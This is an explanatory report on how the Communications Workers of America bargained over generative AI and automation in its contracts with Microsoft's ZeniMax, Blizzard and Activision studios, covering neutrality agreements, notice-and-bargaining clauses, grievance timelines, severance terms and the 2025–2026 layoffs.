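# How the Communications Workers of America bargained over generative AI in game and tech contracts

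## How did the Communications Workers of America come to bargain with Microsoft over AI?

The Communications Workers of America (CWA) is a labor union with members in the United States, Puerto Rico and Canada. CWA (2024) traces its founding to meetings in Chicago and New Orleans in 1938, when it was called the National Federation of Telephone Workers. It took its present name in 1947. Beyond the telephone industry, its members now work in news media, airlines, broadcasting, public service, higher education, health care and manufacturing. The union recruits technology and video game workers through CODE-CWA, the Campaign to Organize Digital Employees. It represents game workers at Microsoft and Sega, and its Alphabet Workers Union includes people who work on AI systems at Google.

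Since 2023 the CWA has been writing rules on artificial intelligence into its contracts with Microsoft's game studios. The rules cover generative AI (software that produces content such as text, images and code) and other kinds of automation. The union got the chance to negotiate them because Microsoft promised not to oppose unions at a large game company it was trying to buy. What the union could demand depended on American labor law, which gives workers limited say over new technology.

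### What an employer has to negotiate

When most workers in a group choose a union, it represents the whole group, called the bargaining unit. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labor law, lists the employer's duties in *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*. The employer must negotiate in good faith and sign any collective bargaining agreement, or contract, that the two sides reach. It must also bargain before making certain changes, and it may not bypass the union and deal directly with the workers. If the employer refuses to bargain, the union can file an unfair labor practice charge with the NLRB, but a charge is only an allegation.

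Neither side has to agree to anything. According to the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*, if sufficient good-faith efforts produce no agreement, the employer may declare an impasse and put its last offer into effect. A union that doubts the impasse is real can file a charge and have the NLRB decide whether it is.

The duty to bargain also does not cover every business decision, though employers must always bargain over a change's effects on the unit. If a studio wants software to do some of the testing that people now do by hand, decision bargaining would cover whether the studio may bring in the software at all. Effects bargaining would take the software's arrival as given and cover its consequences for the staff, such as retraining, workload and severance pay.

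The main authority on this is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB*. The company cleaned and maintained nursing homes. It ended its contract with one home and dismissed the workers there, and their union wanted to negotiate. A court of appeals presumed that an employer had to bargain over such a decision unless it could show that bargaining would not serve the purposes of the law. The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that employers need freedom to run their businesses, so they must bargain over a decision that substantially affects the availability of jobs only if bargaining would benefit labor relations more than it would burden the business. First National did not have to bargain over ending the contract, but it did have to bargain over the effects of that decision.

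How this test applies to AI is unsettled. The justices distinguished an earlier case, *Fibreboard* (1964), in which a manufacturer had to bargain over replacing its own maintenance workers with a contractor's. A union could argue that replacing testers with software is much the same. An employer could reply that its choice of production methods goes to the core of running a business. The 1981 opinion leaves automation to be judged case by case, so a union that relies on the statute alone may face a long dispute before learning whether it had a right to bargain.

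A contract can settle in advance whether an employer must bargain over new technology. Most employers want a management rights clause, which lists what they may decide alone, and a broad one can include new technology. A union can instead ask the employer to promise notice and negotiation before the technology arrives. The CWA tells its local officers to check their existing contracts. Its AI toolkit includes a guide to judging whether the contract language can block a new system or force bargaining over it, and a template for requesting information from the employer.

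A contract also provides its own means of enforcement. Most contracts have a grievance procedure, in which the union and the company first try to settle a dispute over an alleged breach themselves. If they fail, an outside arbitrator can decide it. CWA's *It's in Your Contract* describes the union's agreements as backed by the "power to grieve, arbitrate, and enforce."

### Microsoft agrees to stay neutral

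Unions had struggled to organize workers at Microsoft since the late 1990s, when they tried to organize its contractors and temporary workers, according to GeekWire's *Unions finally get a foot in the door at Microsoft*. On June 2, 2022, Microsoft adopted principles for dealing with unions. Brad Smith, the company's president, explained in a blog post that recent union campaigns had persuaded the company that "inevitably these issues will touch on more businesses, potentially including our own," Fortune (2022) reported. But Microsoft also told its employees that they would never need a union to be heard by its leaders.

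Eleven days later Microsoft and the CWA announced a neutrality agreement, a promise by an employer not to oppose its workers' efforts to unionize. Microsoft was then seeking regulators' approval to buy the game company Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion, and the agreement was to take effect at Activision 60 days after the purchase closed. In the joint announcement, Microsoft (2022) promised to let employees talk freely with each other and with union representatives about joining, and to give them a streamlined way of choosing that could keep their choice confidential. Any dispute the two organizations could not settle would go to expedited arbitration. *CWA and Microsoft Announce Historic Labor Neutrality Agreement*, from the union's broadcasting arm, NABET-CWA, adds that organizers would have access to the workplace and that workers could either sign a card or vote in a confidential ballot,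 with a neutral third party overseeing the process in place of an NLRB election.

In return, the union backed the purchase. Chris Shelton, then its president, said the agreement dealt with the CWA's earlier concerns about the purchase and that "as a result, we support its approval." This looks very much like a trade, whatever else Microsoft's leaders believed about unions. The Federal Trade Commission still sued in December 2022 to block the deal.

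The first workers to benefit were at another company, ZeniMax Media, which Microsoft had bought in 2021. ZeniMax owns Bethesda Softworks and series such as *The Elder Scrolls* and *Fallout*. When about 300 of its quality assurance (QA) workers, who test games for faults, set out to unionize, Microsoft agreed to apply the same terms to them. On January 3, 2023, the CWA announced that a majority had chosen the union. O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft just got its first ever labor union in the U.S*, reported that the testers worked in Maryland and Texas and that their campaign had begun before Microsoft took over. Wayne Dayberry, a senior tester, told O'Brien that the industry treated QA staff as "replaceable cogs." The testers therefore already wanted a union, and by Dayberry's account neutrality removed the fear of retaliation. It also spared them the longer NLRB process.

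Microsoft completed the Activision purchase in October 2023 and reaffirmed its commitments the same day (Microsoft, 2023). Sixty days from then was mid-December, but CWA later gave April 2024 as the date the Activision agreement took effect. In 2024 the two sides extended similar terms to all eligible workers at ZeniMax, a group that one union member put in the thousands. That extension is harder to explain as a way of getting the merger approved, since Microsoft already owned Activision.

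These agreements are binding, and the CWA can take a breach to arbitration. But they govern only how workers unionize, and leave pay, layoffs and AI for each unit to negotiate afterwards. The ZeniMax testers were the first to do so.

### What the union wanted from AI

While the testers were negotiating, the CWA was developing a position on AI for all its members. In August 2023, its executive board set up a Committee on Artificial Intelligence with members from call centers, telecommunications, journalism and technology, including Google workers who build AI systems. The CWA reported that the committee met weekly. The union published the committee's principles in early December in *Communications Workers of America Announces Union Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

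The committee did not ask for a ban. Its stated goal was to share the benefits of new technology broadly, and it gave the union's negotiators three instructions. They should hold managers accountable for what AI does to workers, and refuse to treat those effects as inevitable. They should raise AI early, demand openness from employers and check whether new tools could slip past protections already in their contracts. And they should seek a voice for workers at every stage of a tool's development and introduction, including the choice of what the tool is for. The committee also listed harms that contracts should guard against:

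- invasive surveillance
- unfair automated decisions on hiring, discipline and pay
- faster and more stressful work
- cuts in pay or benefits
- the loss of work that union members do

The demand for a voice in what a tool is for goes well beyond effects bargaining, which begins after the employer has decided. Employers have no general duty to grant that voice, so the union has to win it in negotiation. The principles do not bind any employer and are better read as a list of demands. CWA's later *People-Powered Principles for AI* adds a plan for workers displaced by AI, protection for workers' digital likenesses and a right to refuse work on AI systems they consider unethical.

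Days after the committee's principles appeared, the ZeniMax testers reached a tentative agreement with Microsoft on AI. Microsoft mainly promised to give notice and, on request, to bargain over AI's effects. A Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2023) noted that the language set no detailed limits. But it quoted Claude Cummings Jr., who had succeeded Shelton as CWA president, as saying that in an enforceable contract "Microsoft is bound to follow through."

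### The partnership with the AFL-CIO

In the same week, on December 11, 2023, Microsoft announced a separate arrangement with the AFL-CIO, the federation to which the CWA and most large American unions belong. The AFL-CIO then had 60 member unions representing 12.5 million people. The two organizations called the arrangement the first partnership on AI between a labor organization and a technology company, and their joint press release lists three goals for it (Microsoft, 2023).

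One goal of the partnership was education. Microsoft's experts would hold learning sessions for labor leaders and workers from the winter of 2024, put further material online and run workshops for particular occupations through 2026. Microsoft would also explore career and technical education with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). Another goal was to get workers' views to the people who build Microsoft's AI products, at first through summits hosted by Microsoft. The last was to work together on policy by backing more registered apprenticeships, seeking public funding for technical education and developing training material with the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute.

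The announcement also included a neutrality framework for other AFL-CIO unions. Noam Scheiber reported in The New York Times' *Microsoft Agrees to Remain Neutral in Union Campaigns* that after ZeniMax, CWA officials had expected Microsoft to stay neutral elsewhere in the company, but it had never explicitly agreed to. Microsoft now made that commitment publicly, and roughly 100,000 workers in the United States could use it. Formally, though, the framework lets each group negotiate its own neutrality agreement on similar terms. Davalos and Eidelson (2023), in *Microsoft and Labor Unions Form 'Historic' Alliance on AI*, called it a "template." Smith told Reuters, in a report reposted as Ohio AFL-CIO's *Microsoft, AFL-CIO Reach Deal on AI, Labor Neutrality*, that the commitment also covered employees of Microsoft's suppliers.

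"I can't sit here and say it will never displace a job," Smith said of AI at the launch. "I don't think that would be honest." He argued that AI should make jobs better, for instance by taking over tedious tasks, and he expected it to create new kinds of work. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, praised Microsoft for a commitment to labor rights that no other technology giant had made, and pointed out that it was in writing. She described the partnership as "a co-creation process" in which unions would help shape the technology, according to *Microsoft and AFL-CIO Partner on Developing AI*, from SHRM, an association of human resources managers.

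In the same article, Ben Armstrong, who co-directed a working group on generative AI at MIT, warned that workers asked about a tool may suggest ways to do a task faster or better, while the technology team may want to automate the task altogether. He thought full automation was usually neither cheaper nor more reliable. Still, a feedback session cannot settle that conflict if the company alone decides what to do with the feedback.

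### Whether anyone can enforce it

People's World's *Early victory on the AI front* shows Shuler and Smith signing a document, but its terms were not public. Philip Freeman, a research trainee at the European Trade Union Institute, concluded in Social Europe's *AFL-CIO/Microsoft AI partnership* that it was neither a collective agreement nor, apparently, any other kind of binding contract. It would depend on Microsoft's goodwill, and Freeman could not see what redress the federation would have if the company changed its mind.

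Freeman was working from the press release, so an unpublished clause could prove him wrong, though nothing made public since the signing suggests there is one. The announced terms on training, feedback and policy include no arbitration procedure and no penalty. Labor law doesn't provide a way to enforce them either, because an employer owes the duty to bargain to the union that represents a particular unit, and the AFL-CIO is a federation of such unions. If Microsoft canceled the workshops, the federation could complain publicly, but it has no obvious place to take a case.

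A union could use the neutrality framework to negotiate its own agreement with Microsoft. If that agreement included arbitration, as the CWA's did, the union could enforce it. The framework alone gives a group of workers only a basis for asking for such an agreement. CWA's *ZeniMax Workers Reach Agreement with Microsoft on Contractors and AI* reports that union president Cummings made much the same distinction at the launch. He called the framework a "roadmap" for groups without neutrality agreements, and said that the ZeniMax testers would have the principles discussed that day in a legally binding contract.

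### What the partnership has produced

In 2024 Microsoft hosted a two-day AI Labor Summit, which ended at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, and was closed to the press and public. GeekWire reported that leaders of unions for teachers, electricians, nurses, public employees, communications workers and entertainment workers attended. Asked how workers' views would influence products, Smith gave an early example from the company's work with the AFT, which was automating basic chores for teachers, such as turning Word documents into PowerPoint slides. That is convenient for teachers, but it doesn't give them a say over whether their employer adopts a tool. There is little public evidence of later summits, or of Microsoft changing a product because a union objected to it.

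The clearest results are in education. In 2025 the AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, started the National Academy for AI Instruction with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to offer free training to the AFT's 1.8 million members. AFT president Randi Weingarten linked Microsoft's help to the collaboration announced in December 2023, so the academy can be credited partly to that collaboration.

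In September 2026 the two teachers' unions and Microsoft announced a privacy and safety standard for AI in schools. It bars using student and educator data to train AI models and requires human oversight of AI decisions. The standard came after months of separate negotiation, and the AFT did not credit the 2023 partnership when announcing it. Weingarten said that "anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list." Microsoft promised in its *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* to offer the protections to every school district in the United States from November 1, 2026, as an addition to new or existing agreements. Any contractual rights would therefore belong to the districts, as Microsoft's customers, and the announced terms cover data, safety and transparency, not jobs.

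## What must Microsoft's studios do before they bring in AI?

Before ZeniMax brings in an AI tool that may affect its testers' work, it must notify the union and, if the union asks, bargain over the effects, but it does not need the union's consent. The contracts that Blizzard workers ratified in September 2026 are stricter about timing but, according to the workers, also leave the decision to adopt AI to management.

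### The AI article at ZeniMax

The ZeniMax rules are in Article 15 of CWA's *Agreement Between ZeniMax Media Inc. (Quality Assurance) and Communications Workers of America* (2025). The agreement runs from June 19, 2025, to April 30, 2028. Article 15 is about a page long and has four sections.

Section 1 defines AI as a computer system's ability to deal with ambiguity by making predictions from past data and learning from its errors. Generative AI is the kind that uses neural networks to find patterns in data and produce something new, such as text, photos, video or code. A company could argue that the definition of AI excludes a finished model that no longer learns from its errors, and it certainly excludes a plain script that clicks through a game's menus. Neither exclusion would help the company much, because the duty in Section 4 also covers "any other automation tools."

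Section 2 is a statement of purpose. AI must be "human-centered," meaning that its makers and users should apply it in a way that "augments human ingenuity and capabilities." Section 3 commits the employer to applying six principles that Microsoft had already announced for its own products. AI systems should treat people fairly, work reliably and safely, respect privacy, include everyone and be understandable, and the people who design and deploy them should be accountable for how they operate. The stated goal is that tools should "benefit rather than harm workers."

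Section 4, a single sentence, contains the only procedure. When AI or other automation "may impact work performed by bargaining unit employees," the employer must notify the union and, if the union requests it, "bargain the impacts." The threshold is low because the union only has to show that a tool might affect the work, not that anyone has lost a job to it. If the union receives a notice and doesn't request bargaining, Section 4 requires nothing more of the employer.

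This wording is much older than the contract. The CWA announced a tentative agreement on AI on December 11, 2023, when the unit had 376 members, according to Speed Matters' *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA collective bargaining yields first-of-its-kind tentative agreement*. Bloomberg saw the draft, and the phrases quoted in its report, which Insurance Journal carried, all reappear in the 2025 text. The two sides seem to have settled AI early and left it alone while they negotiated the rest of the contract. They reached a tentative deal on the whole contract in May 2025, and the workers ratified it in June, as Engadget's *ZeniMax and Microsoft ratify union agreement* (2025) reported. The AI article remained a draft for the eighteen months until ratification, and it apparently did not change in that time, even though generative AI changed a great deal.

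### What management still decides alone

Article 15, the AI article, can only be understood alongside Article 2, the management rights clause. Article 2 reserves to the employer the right to determine the "methods, processes, and means of performing the work" and to abolish positions. The employer does not have to bargain over a decision to use these rights unless another part of the contract specifically requires it. Section 4 of Article 15 covers only impacts, so it does not require bargaining over the decision itself.

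Without a contract, the testers could have used the *Fibreboard* argument to demand bargaining over the decision to bring in AI. They appear to have given that up until April 2028 in return for a definite right to bargain over the decision's effects.

Article 2 helps the union on timing. The employer must give 14 calendar days' notice of changes to policies, benefits or established practices that affect employees' jobs or working conditions, except in an emergency beyond its control. If the union asks, the employer must also bargain over the effects before it makes the change. Section 4 of the AI article doesn't include the 14-day notice period or the word "before."

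Microsoft and the union could disagree about whether the 14-day rule applies to AI. The company could argue that Article 15 is the specific rule for AI and sets no deadline, or that buying a tool does not change an "established practice." The union could answer that a new way of testing does change an established practice, and that nothing in Article 15 suspends the general rule. The union's reading looks stronger, since notice given after the change would be of little use for bargaining. Dylan Burton, a senior tester whose name is on the contract's signature page, also understood the AI article this way in 2023, telling Speed Matters that it would let workers address the impacts "before their potential implementation."

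Even on that reading, the protection is modest. Two weeks is a short time to judge software the testers have never used, and if the talks ended in a genuine impasse, the employer could go ahead anyway.

Article 15 has no notice period of its own and gives the union no veto. It doesn't ban any use of AI, including writing bug reports or rating testers. It also doesn't list what a notice must contain, so the union may have to request basic facts about a tool before it can bargain over it. The CWA's AI committee had wanted workers to have a voice in what a tool is for, but the testers' contract doesn't include that.

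### Job descriptions and new job titles

Some of the union's stronger powers over AI come from parts of the contract that don't mention it. In a memorandum in the last pages, the employer agrees not to change existing job titles and descriptions without the union's agreement. A studio would therefore need the union's consent to redefine a tester as someone who supervises an automated testing system, though the memorandum doesn't let the union block the system itself.

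A studio could try to get around it by changing people's daily work without changing their job descriptions. The memorandum records the union's complaint that some testers already do work their descriptions don't cover. The employer promised to review what people were actually doing and to open talks on new titles and descriptions within 270 days of ratification. Article 17 also restricts this approach. If a studio assigns duties materially outside someone's usual work, the assignment must be temporary, can't last more than nine months without the union's agreement, and must pay at least 8 percent more.

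Article 1 requires the employer to give 30 days' notice of a new nonsupervisory QA classification, and the employer can't fill the position until the two sides agree on wages. So if ZeniMax wanted to create a job running AI test tools within the QA unit, the union could delay it by rejecting the proposed pay. These rules wouldn't stop a studio from buying software that needs no new job.

### When a tool arrives without notice

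Suppose a studio doesn't tell the union that it has started using a tool to write test cases, the step-by-step instructions testers follow to check a feature. The union finds out when the tool's first test cases appear in testers' queues.

Article 11 bars strikes, slowdowns and boycotts for the life of the contract, even to protest an alleged unfair labor practice. In return, the employer may not lock workers out. Testers who jointly refused to run the new cases would probably be breaking the contract themselves. Under Article 9, workers can still go to government agencies such as the NLRB, but the remedy within the contract is to file a grievance.

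The grievance goes first to a supervisor, then to the department head, then to the company's labor relations staff. At each step the company has 15 business days to hold a meeting and 15 more to answer in writing. After each of the first two answers, the union has 15 business days to move up a step. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the calendar looks like this, ignoring holidays:

| Stage | Longest time allowed | Days since the union learned of the tool |
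|---|---|---|
| Filing the grievance | 30 calendar days | 30 |
| Step 1: supervisor | 45 business days | 93 |
| Step 2: department head | 45 business days | 156 |
| Step 3: labor relations | 30 business days | 198 |
| Union gives notice of arbitration | 60 calendar days | 258 |
| Choosing an arbitrator | 5 business days | 265 |
| Hearing | 6 months | about 447 |

That is almost 15 months, or more than two-fifths of the contract's term. Mediation, which the union can try first, has no time limit and would add to the total. An extension agreed to by both sides would also add time, as would waiting for an arbitrator to have a free date.

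The contract is also inconsistent about one deadline. The arbitration paragraph gives the union 60 calendar days after the Step 3 answer, but under Step 3 the grievance lapses if the union does not advance it within 15 business days. A careful union would meet the shorter deadline, which shortens the longest route to a little over 13 months.

The union controls much of the delay. If it filed on the first day and appealed every answer immediately, the same process would take about ten months, most of it spent waiting for the company to reply and the arbitrator to be available. If the company missed a deadline, the union could go straight to the next step. Otherwise, both sides must agree to skip a step.

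Nothing in Article 9 requires the studio to switch the tool off during this process, and the arbitrator has no deadline for ruling after the hearing. The union would have a good case that the studio breached the contract, because whether the studio gave notice is a plain question of fact. The remedy is harder to predict. The arbitrator's order is final and binding, but the arbitrator may not add to the contract. An order to give notice and bargain would easily fall within that limit. The union could also ask for the tool's withdrawal until bargaining ended, relying on the promise in Article 2 to bargain effects first, but a permanent ban would go beyond what the parties agreed to.

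### How far the principles bind the company

CWA president Cummings responded to the complaint that the AI language sets no detailed limits by saying that an enforceable contract still binds Microsoft. That is a good answer for Section 4, because the union can grieve a failure to give notice or to bargain, and it doesn't need more detailed language to prove one.

The grievance procedure in Article 9 also covers the six principles. The negotiators exempted several matters from that procedure, including performance reviews, remote-work exceptions and the dismissal of newly hired staff. They did not exempt the AI article, so they presumably meant it to be enforceable.

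It is harder to predict how an arbitrator would apply the principles. A grievance might succeed against software that gave some testers low scores nobody could explain, since the systems are supposed to be fair and understandable. But the principles are a weak defense against losing work to AI, because a tool that did half the team's work accurately, securely and without bias could satisfy all six. The line about benefiting rather than harming workers is only a goal, and an arbitrator would have to weigh it against the employer's express right to abolish positions.

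The principles still have some value to the union because ZeniMax can't change the version in the contract before April 2028 without the union's agreement, while Microsoft can rewrite its published version whenever it likes. Cummings overstated how widely the promises apply. ZeniMax Media Inc. signed the contract for its QA staff, so the promises don't bind Microsoft across the rest of its business.

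### Raven and the first Blizzard contract

Raven Software's testers ratified the next contract in August 2025. PC Gamer's *After 3 years of negotiations with Microsoft, Blizzard QA workers win* reports that it took them three years to get it. It is unclear what they won on AI. GamesBeat's *Blizzard QA workers ratify union contract with Microsoft* (2026) gives the date of Raven's contract but none of its AI terms, and assuming that they match ZeniMax's would be a guess.

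On February 2, 2026, more than 60 testers at Blizzard's offices in Albany, New York, and Austin, Texas, ratified a three-year contract. Engadget's *Blizzard's quality assurance workers finally have a union contract* put the bargaining at almost three years. GamesBeat described the AI rules as "intended to prevent AI from replacing or harming workers." That describes a purpose, so it would fit a clause that only required talks about job losses as well as one that forbade them, even though the wording sounds stronger than anything in the ZeniMax text. A larger Blizzard agreement absorbed the contract that September.

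### One set of terms for all of Blizzard

The larger agreement began as several separate negotiations. Jacobin's *Video Game Workers at Blizzard Won First Union Contracts* (2026) reports that about 500 *World of Warcraft* workers unionized in 2024, and that units on *Overwatch*, *Diablo* and Blizzard's story and franchise team followed in 2025. The *Warcraft* unit got most of the bargaining dates. In Aftermath's *After Years Of Company Stalling, Blizzard Workers Win Mega-Contract*, *Diablo* artist Mahreen Fatima complained that the company "dragged its feet" and gave the other units very little time.

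Paul Cox of the *Warcraft* team gave a more forgiving explanation in an interview for *'It is a really good time to be at Blizzard'* (Tolbert, 2026). Cox said the people chairing the talks kept changing and everyone had to learn how to deal with each newcomer, which took up nearly a year. Both explanations could be true. Once both chairs were settled, the sessions went from two or three a month to two or three a week.

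The workers' best argument was that separate contracts would be a nuisance for the company too. Their bargaining chair asked whether Blizzard wanted to negotiate at eight tables more or less permanently. A few hundred employees were also regularly making noise around the orc statue on Blizzard's campus, and BlizzCon, the company's fan convention, was days away. Cox doubted that anger over Microsoft's layoffs had moved management much. The final talks took about 70 hours over five days. On September 9, 2026, the CWA announced that nearly 1,900 workers had ratified contracts with the same terms.

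If AI would materially affect the work of union employees, Blizzard must bargain over its impacts before introducing it. In the contract's AI article, the parties also acknowledge that AI tools may be useful "to support human judgment and creativity," and that AI-assisted work remains subject to "appropriate human control and review for accuracy and quality." *Blizzard Workers Ratify Union Contract With Microsoft* (Valentine, 2026) gives the fullest account of these terms.

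The ZeniMax article has no equivalent to this review language. If a studio shipped machine-written dialogue or code that no person had checked, the union could cite it. But the word "appropriate" gives management wide discretion, and the review is meant to ensure the game's quality, so a studio would seem to comply if one person checked the output of a tool that had replaced five workers.

Blizzard's bargaining terms are clearer than ZeniMax's because the AI article itself requires bargaining before the tool is introduced, so the union would not have to rely on a management rights clause for that rule. But they are also narrower, since the tool's effect must be material, while at ZeniMax it is enough that a tool "may impact" the work. If Blizzard introduced the test-case tool without notice, the company would probably argue first that the effect was not material.

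It is safer to assume that Blizzard must bargain over the effects of AI, but not over whether to use it. Cox told Aftermath that the company has to talk to the union before introducing AI that affects working conditions, "and we get to negotiate over the impact of that." CWA wrote in its announcement that Blizzard must now "discuss, evaluate, and bargain over the usage" of AI, which could mean bargaining over whether to use it at all, but neither Valentine's account nor the workers' supports that broader reading.

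Alison Veneto, an editor at Blizzard, defended the lack of detail. The contracts last four to five years, depending on the unit, and she told Aftermath that nobody knows what AI will be doing by the end of them. A ban on particular tools could be obsolete within a year, while a duty to bargain applies to whatever comes next. But this doesn't justify limiting the talks to AI's impacts, because a union could have asked for general wording that also covered the decision to use AI.

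Cox said that AI will also be a regular topic at Blizzard's labor-management committee. ZeniMax's committee meets quarterly and could discuss AI, but the ZeniMax contract doesn't put AI on the agenda or let the committee bargain. Regular talks may matter at Blizzard. Fatima said that some teams there were already experimenting with AI more than others, depending on who led them, and that employees who raised concerns had felt that leaders weren't always listening.

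A fifth contract followed on December 3, 2026, for more than 260 testers at Activision. CWA said its gains included "guardrails on unilateral AI implementations in the workplace." The word "unilateral" suggests that the company must consult or bargain first, as at Blizzard, but the union did not quote the clause. The testers had authorized a strike when talks stalled. Jenna Huffman, a member of their bargaining committee, said the threat of a strike around the release of the new *Call of Duty* "really lit a fire under the company" (Carpenter, 2026, *Activision QA Workers On Call of Duty Finalize Union Contract*). Workers at ZeniMax gave up the ability to threaten a strike when they signed their contract.

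### Whether anyone has used the clauses

There is no known public record of a notice, bargaining session or grievance under any of these AI clauses. Fatima told Aftermath that workers at ZeniMax and in Blizzard's QA unit had already learned that the company "will violate the contract," but gave no example and did not mention AI. Law360's *CWA Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating* reported that the CWA asked the NLRB to step in after Microsoft laid off more than 400 union members in 2026, but that complaint concerns the layoffs.

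The lack of public reports is weak evidence either way. Notices go to the union, and the first three grievance steps at ZeniMax are internal, so a dispute could begin and end without outsiders hearing of it. Arbitration is more likely to become public, as it did when the union at the news outlet POLITICO took an AI dispute to an arbitrator. But even a grievance from the first week of the ZeniMax contract could have taken until September 2026 to reach a hearing, and the Blizzard-wide contracts are only three months old.

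## Do the contracts protect jobs?

The contracts give laid-off workers notice, severance pay and some chance of returning, but management still decides whether to lay people off. ZeniMax laid off testers twice within thirteen months of signing their contract.

### What a laid-off tester gets at ZeniMax

CWA's contract with ZeniMax lists layoffs among management's rights. Article 27 requires the company to give the affected workers and the union 60 days' notice of a layoff and, if the union asks, to bargain over the impacts "as soon as possible." The article does not require the company to delay the layoff until the two sides agree.

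Workers stay on base pay for the 60 days, though the company can bar them from the office with 48 hours' notice. Those who then sign a severance agreement and release get one week's pay for every six months of employment, with a minimum of four weeks and a maximum of 39. The company also pays their health insurance premiums for up to six months.

Long service raises the payment but doesn't give anyone a right to keep their job. The company may weigh length of service alongside business needs, skills and performance when choosing which positions to cut.

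The contract's recall rights are weak. Laid-off testers can stay on a recall list for a year after their last day, and the company must look at the list before it considers other candidates for a job in the unit. But choosing someone from it "is at the Employer's discretion and is not required." The list also helps little while the unit is shrinking, because few jobs open.

Article 27 also lets the company offer a voluntary separation plan that gives people who choose to leave two weeks' pay for every six months worked, with a minimum of eight weeks and a maximum of 45. If the company rejects a valid application and then cuts that person's position within a year, it must pay the higher amount. The company doesn't have to offer a plan before a layoff, and the union complained in 2026 that it hadn't offered one.

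### Outsourcing and AI

The contract's strongest job protection is its limit on outsourcing. Article 29 lets ZeniMax give testers' work to "internal or external workers," but the contracting must not "directly result" in layoffs, lost positions or shorter hours. That goes further than the *Fibreboard* decision, which required an employer to bargain over such a change but didn't forbid it. The union would still have to prove that the contracting directly caused the loss, which could be hard if the company cut jobs for several reasons.

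The ZeniMax contract has no clause barring layoffs caused by AI. If ZeniMax dismissed testers and replaced them with a vendor's testers, the union would have a good case under Article 29. If it replaced them with software, the union could demand bargaining over the impacts and severance under Article 27, but no rule in the contract would prohibit the layoff. The case would be less clear if a vendor's staff used AI to do the testing. The union could argue that this was still contracting to external workers, and the company could reply that the software, not the contracting, had made the testers redundant.

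Windows Central's *ZeniMax QA testers face whiplash and "rancid" work morale* reported that the union had fought to stop Microsoft from replacing internal jobs with outsourced workers or AI tools. The final contract text protects against replacement by outsourced workers but not by AI tools.

### How Blizzard's terms compare

Blizzard's contracts are more generous. Valentine (2026) reports in *1,900 Blizzard Developers Just Won A Union Contract Full Of Protections* that they require 60 days' notice or pay in its place, and one week of severance for every six months of employment. CWA also announced "an extra 4 weeks of severance for union workers regardless of their tenure."

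Blizzard's four weeks appear to be added to the weeks a worker earns through service, while ZeniMax's four weeks are only a minimum. Aftermath described the Blizzard formula as four weeks plus another week for every six months, up to 39 weeks, and CWA's phrase "regardless of their tenure" fits that reading. A Blizzard tester with five years' service would therefore get 14 weeks, against 10 at ZeniMax, where the minimum makes no difference to someone who has already earned more than four. The table shows what those weeks are worth at $25 an hour, the minimum for the QA Tester title when ZeniMax's contract took effect.

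| | ZeniMax testers | Blizzard |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 60 days | 60 days, or pay in its place |
| Severance after five years | 10 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Value at $25 an hour, 40 hours a week | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| Recall period | One year from the last day of employment | 14 months from the layoff announcement |
| Jobs covered by recall | The same or an equivalent title in the QA unit | Any open job in a Blizzard unit for which the worker is qualified |

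Both testers would also receive about eight and a half weeks' pay for the notice period. Under a voluntary separation plan, the ZeniMax tester would get 20 weeks of severance, more than either contract gives for a layoff.

Blizzard's 14-month recall period starts with the layoff announcement, so a worker who serves out 60 days' notice has about a year left after the last day, the same as at ZeniMax. The main improvement is the wider range of jobs to which workers can be recalled. Paul Cox of the *Warcraft* team told Aftermath that people laid off from *Warcraft* could be recalled to *Diablo* if they were qualified. That could help when one game is losing staff and another is hiring.

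CWA calls this a right to be recalled, which sounds much stronger than ZeniMax's discretionary list. Its strength will depend on who judges whether a worker is qualified, and that isn't in the published accounts.

Microsoft had resisted recall rights for the testers' unions. *Xbox Unions In The Dark Despite Negotiating Layoff Protections For Months* (Valentine, 2026) reports that Alison Veneto, the Blizzard editor, found this odd because the company had already rehired many people it had laid off. Morgan Goin, a ZeniMax designer, speculated that managers were protective of their teams and reluctant to accept people from elsewhere.

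The union's negotiators at Blizzard argued that recalling laid-off workers would save the company money. Cox told Tolbert that Blizzard uses internal tools nobody can learn elsewhere, so a new employee needs about a year before working alone. Veneto remembered the union asking for a recall period of 18 months or two years.

### The first layoffs, in July 2025

On July 2, 2025, thirteen days after the ZeniMax contract took effect, Microsoft announced cuts across its Xbox division. ZeniMax laid off 105 QA workers, according to the *CWA/ZeniMax QA Effects Bargaining Update* (2026) from CWA District 2-13, a regional branch of the union. Windows Central put the unit at more than 300 people before the cuts, so it lost up to a third of its members. Goin told Valentine that the union heard about the cuts only about an hour before the public did. That would not by itself breach the contract, because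 the 60 days run from the notice to the end of employment.

Workers at ZeniMax Online Studios also had a union, but no contract. The studio had lost its main project, code-named Blackbird, but Windows Central reported that many workers there were keeping their jobs until the company and the CWA agreed on severance. The testers' severance was already in their contract, so the company had no comparable reason to delay their layoffs.

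A legal notice suggests that bargaining may have delayed some layoffs but did not prevent them. ZeniMax (2025) told Wisconsin's labor department that nine employees in Madison would lose their jobs on September 1. After bargaining with the union, it expected about 30 more to lose theirs on October 15. If those 30 were among the people ZeniMax had kept on during the talks, they stayed employed about six weeks longer than the first nine.

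### The second round, in July 2026

Workers at ZeniMax's other units spent the next winter asking for protection. On February 26, 2026, Goin gave management a pledge with more than a thousand signatures. CWA District 2-13 (2026) reported that the pledge called for an end to layoffs and demanded ways to transfer between jobs, fair severance and advance notice.

On July 6, Microsoft cut 1,600 Xbox jobs and announced plans to cut 1,600 more over the coming fiscal year. Engadget's *Microsoft accused of unfair labor practices* also reported the sale of four studios. The workers' contracts at ZeniMax and Blizzard require a buyer to honor them, so a sale of either company would not end them.

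This time the ZeniMax QA unit lost 124 people. The two rounds of layoffs totaled 229, equal to about three-fifths of the unit's 376 members in December 2023, though hiring and departures in between make it hard to say how many remain. The union counted more than 400 unionized workers laid off across Microsoft's studios, Law360 reported.

Only three groups of testers had contracts at that point, those at ZeniMax, at Raven, and at Blizzard's Albany and Austin offices. Workers at Bethesda Game Studios, id Software, ZeniMax Online Studios and most of Blizzard were still negotiating. Blizzard largely escaped the July cuts, according to Aftermath, and its larger contract came two months later. The remaining 1,600 cuts could therefore be the first test of that contract's recall rights.

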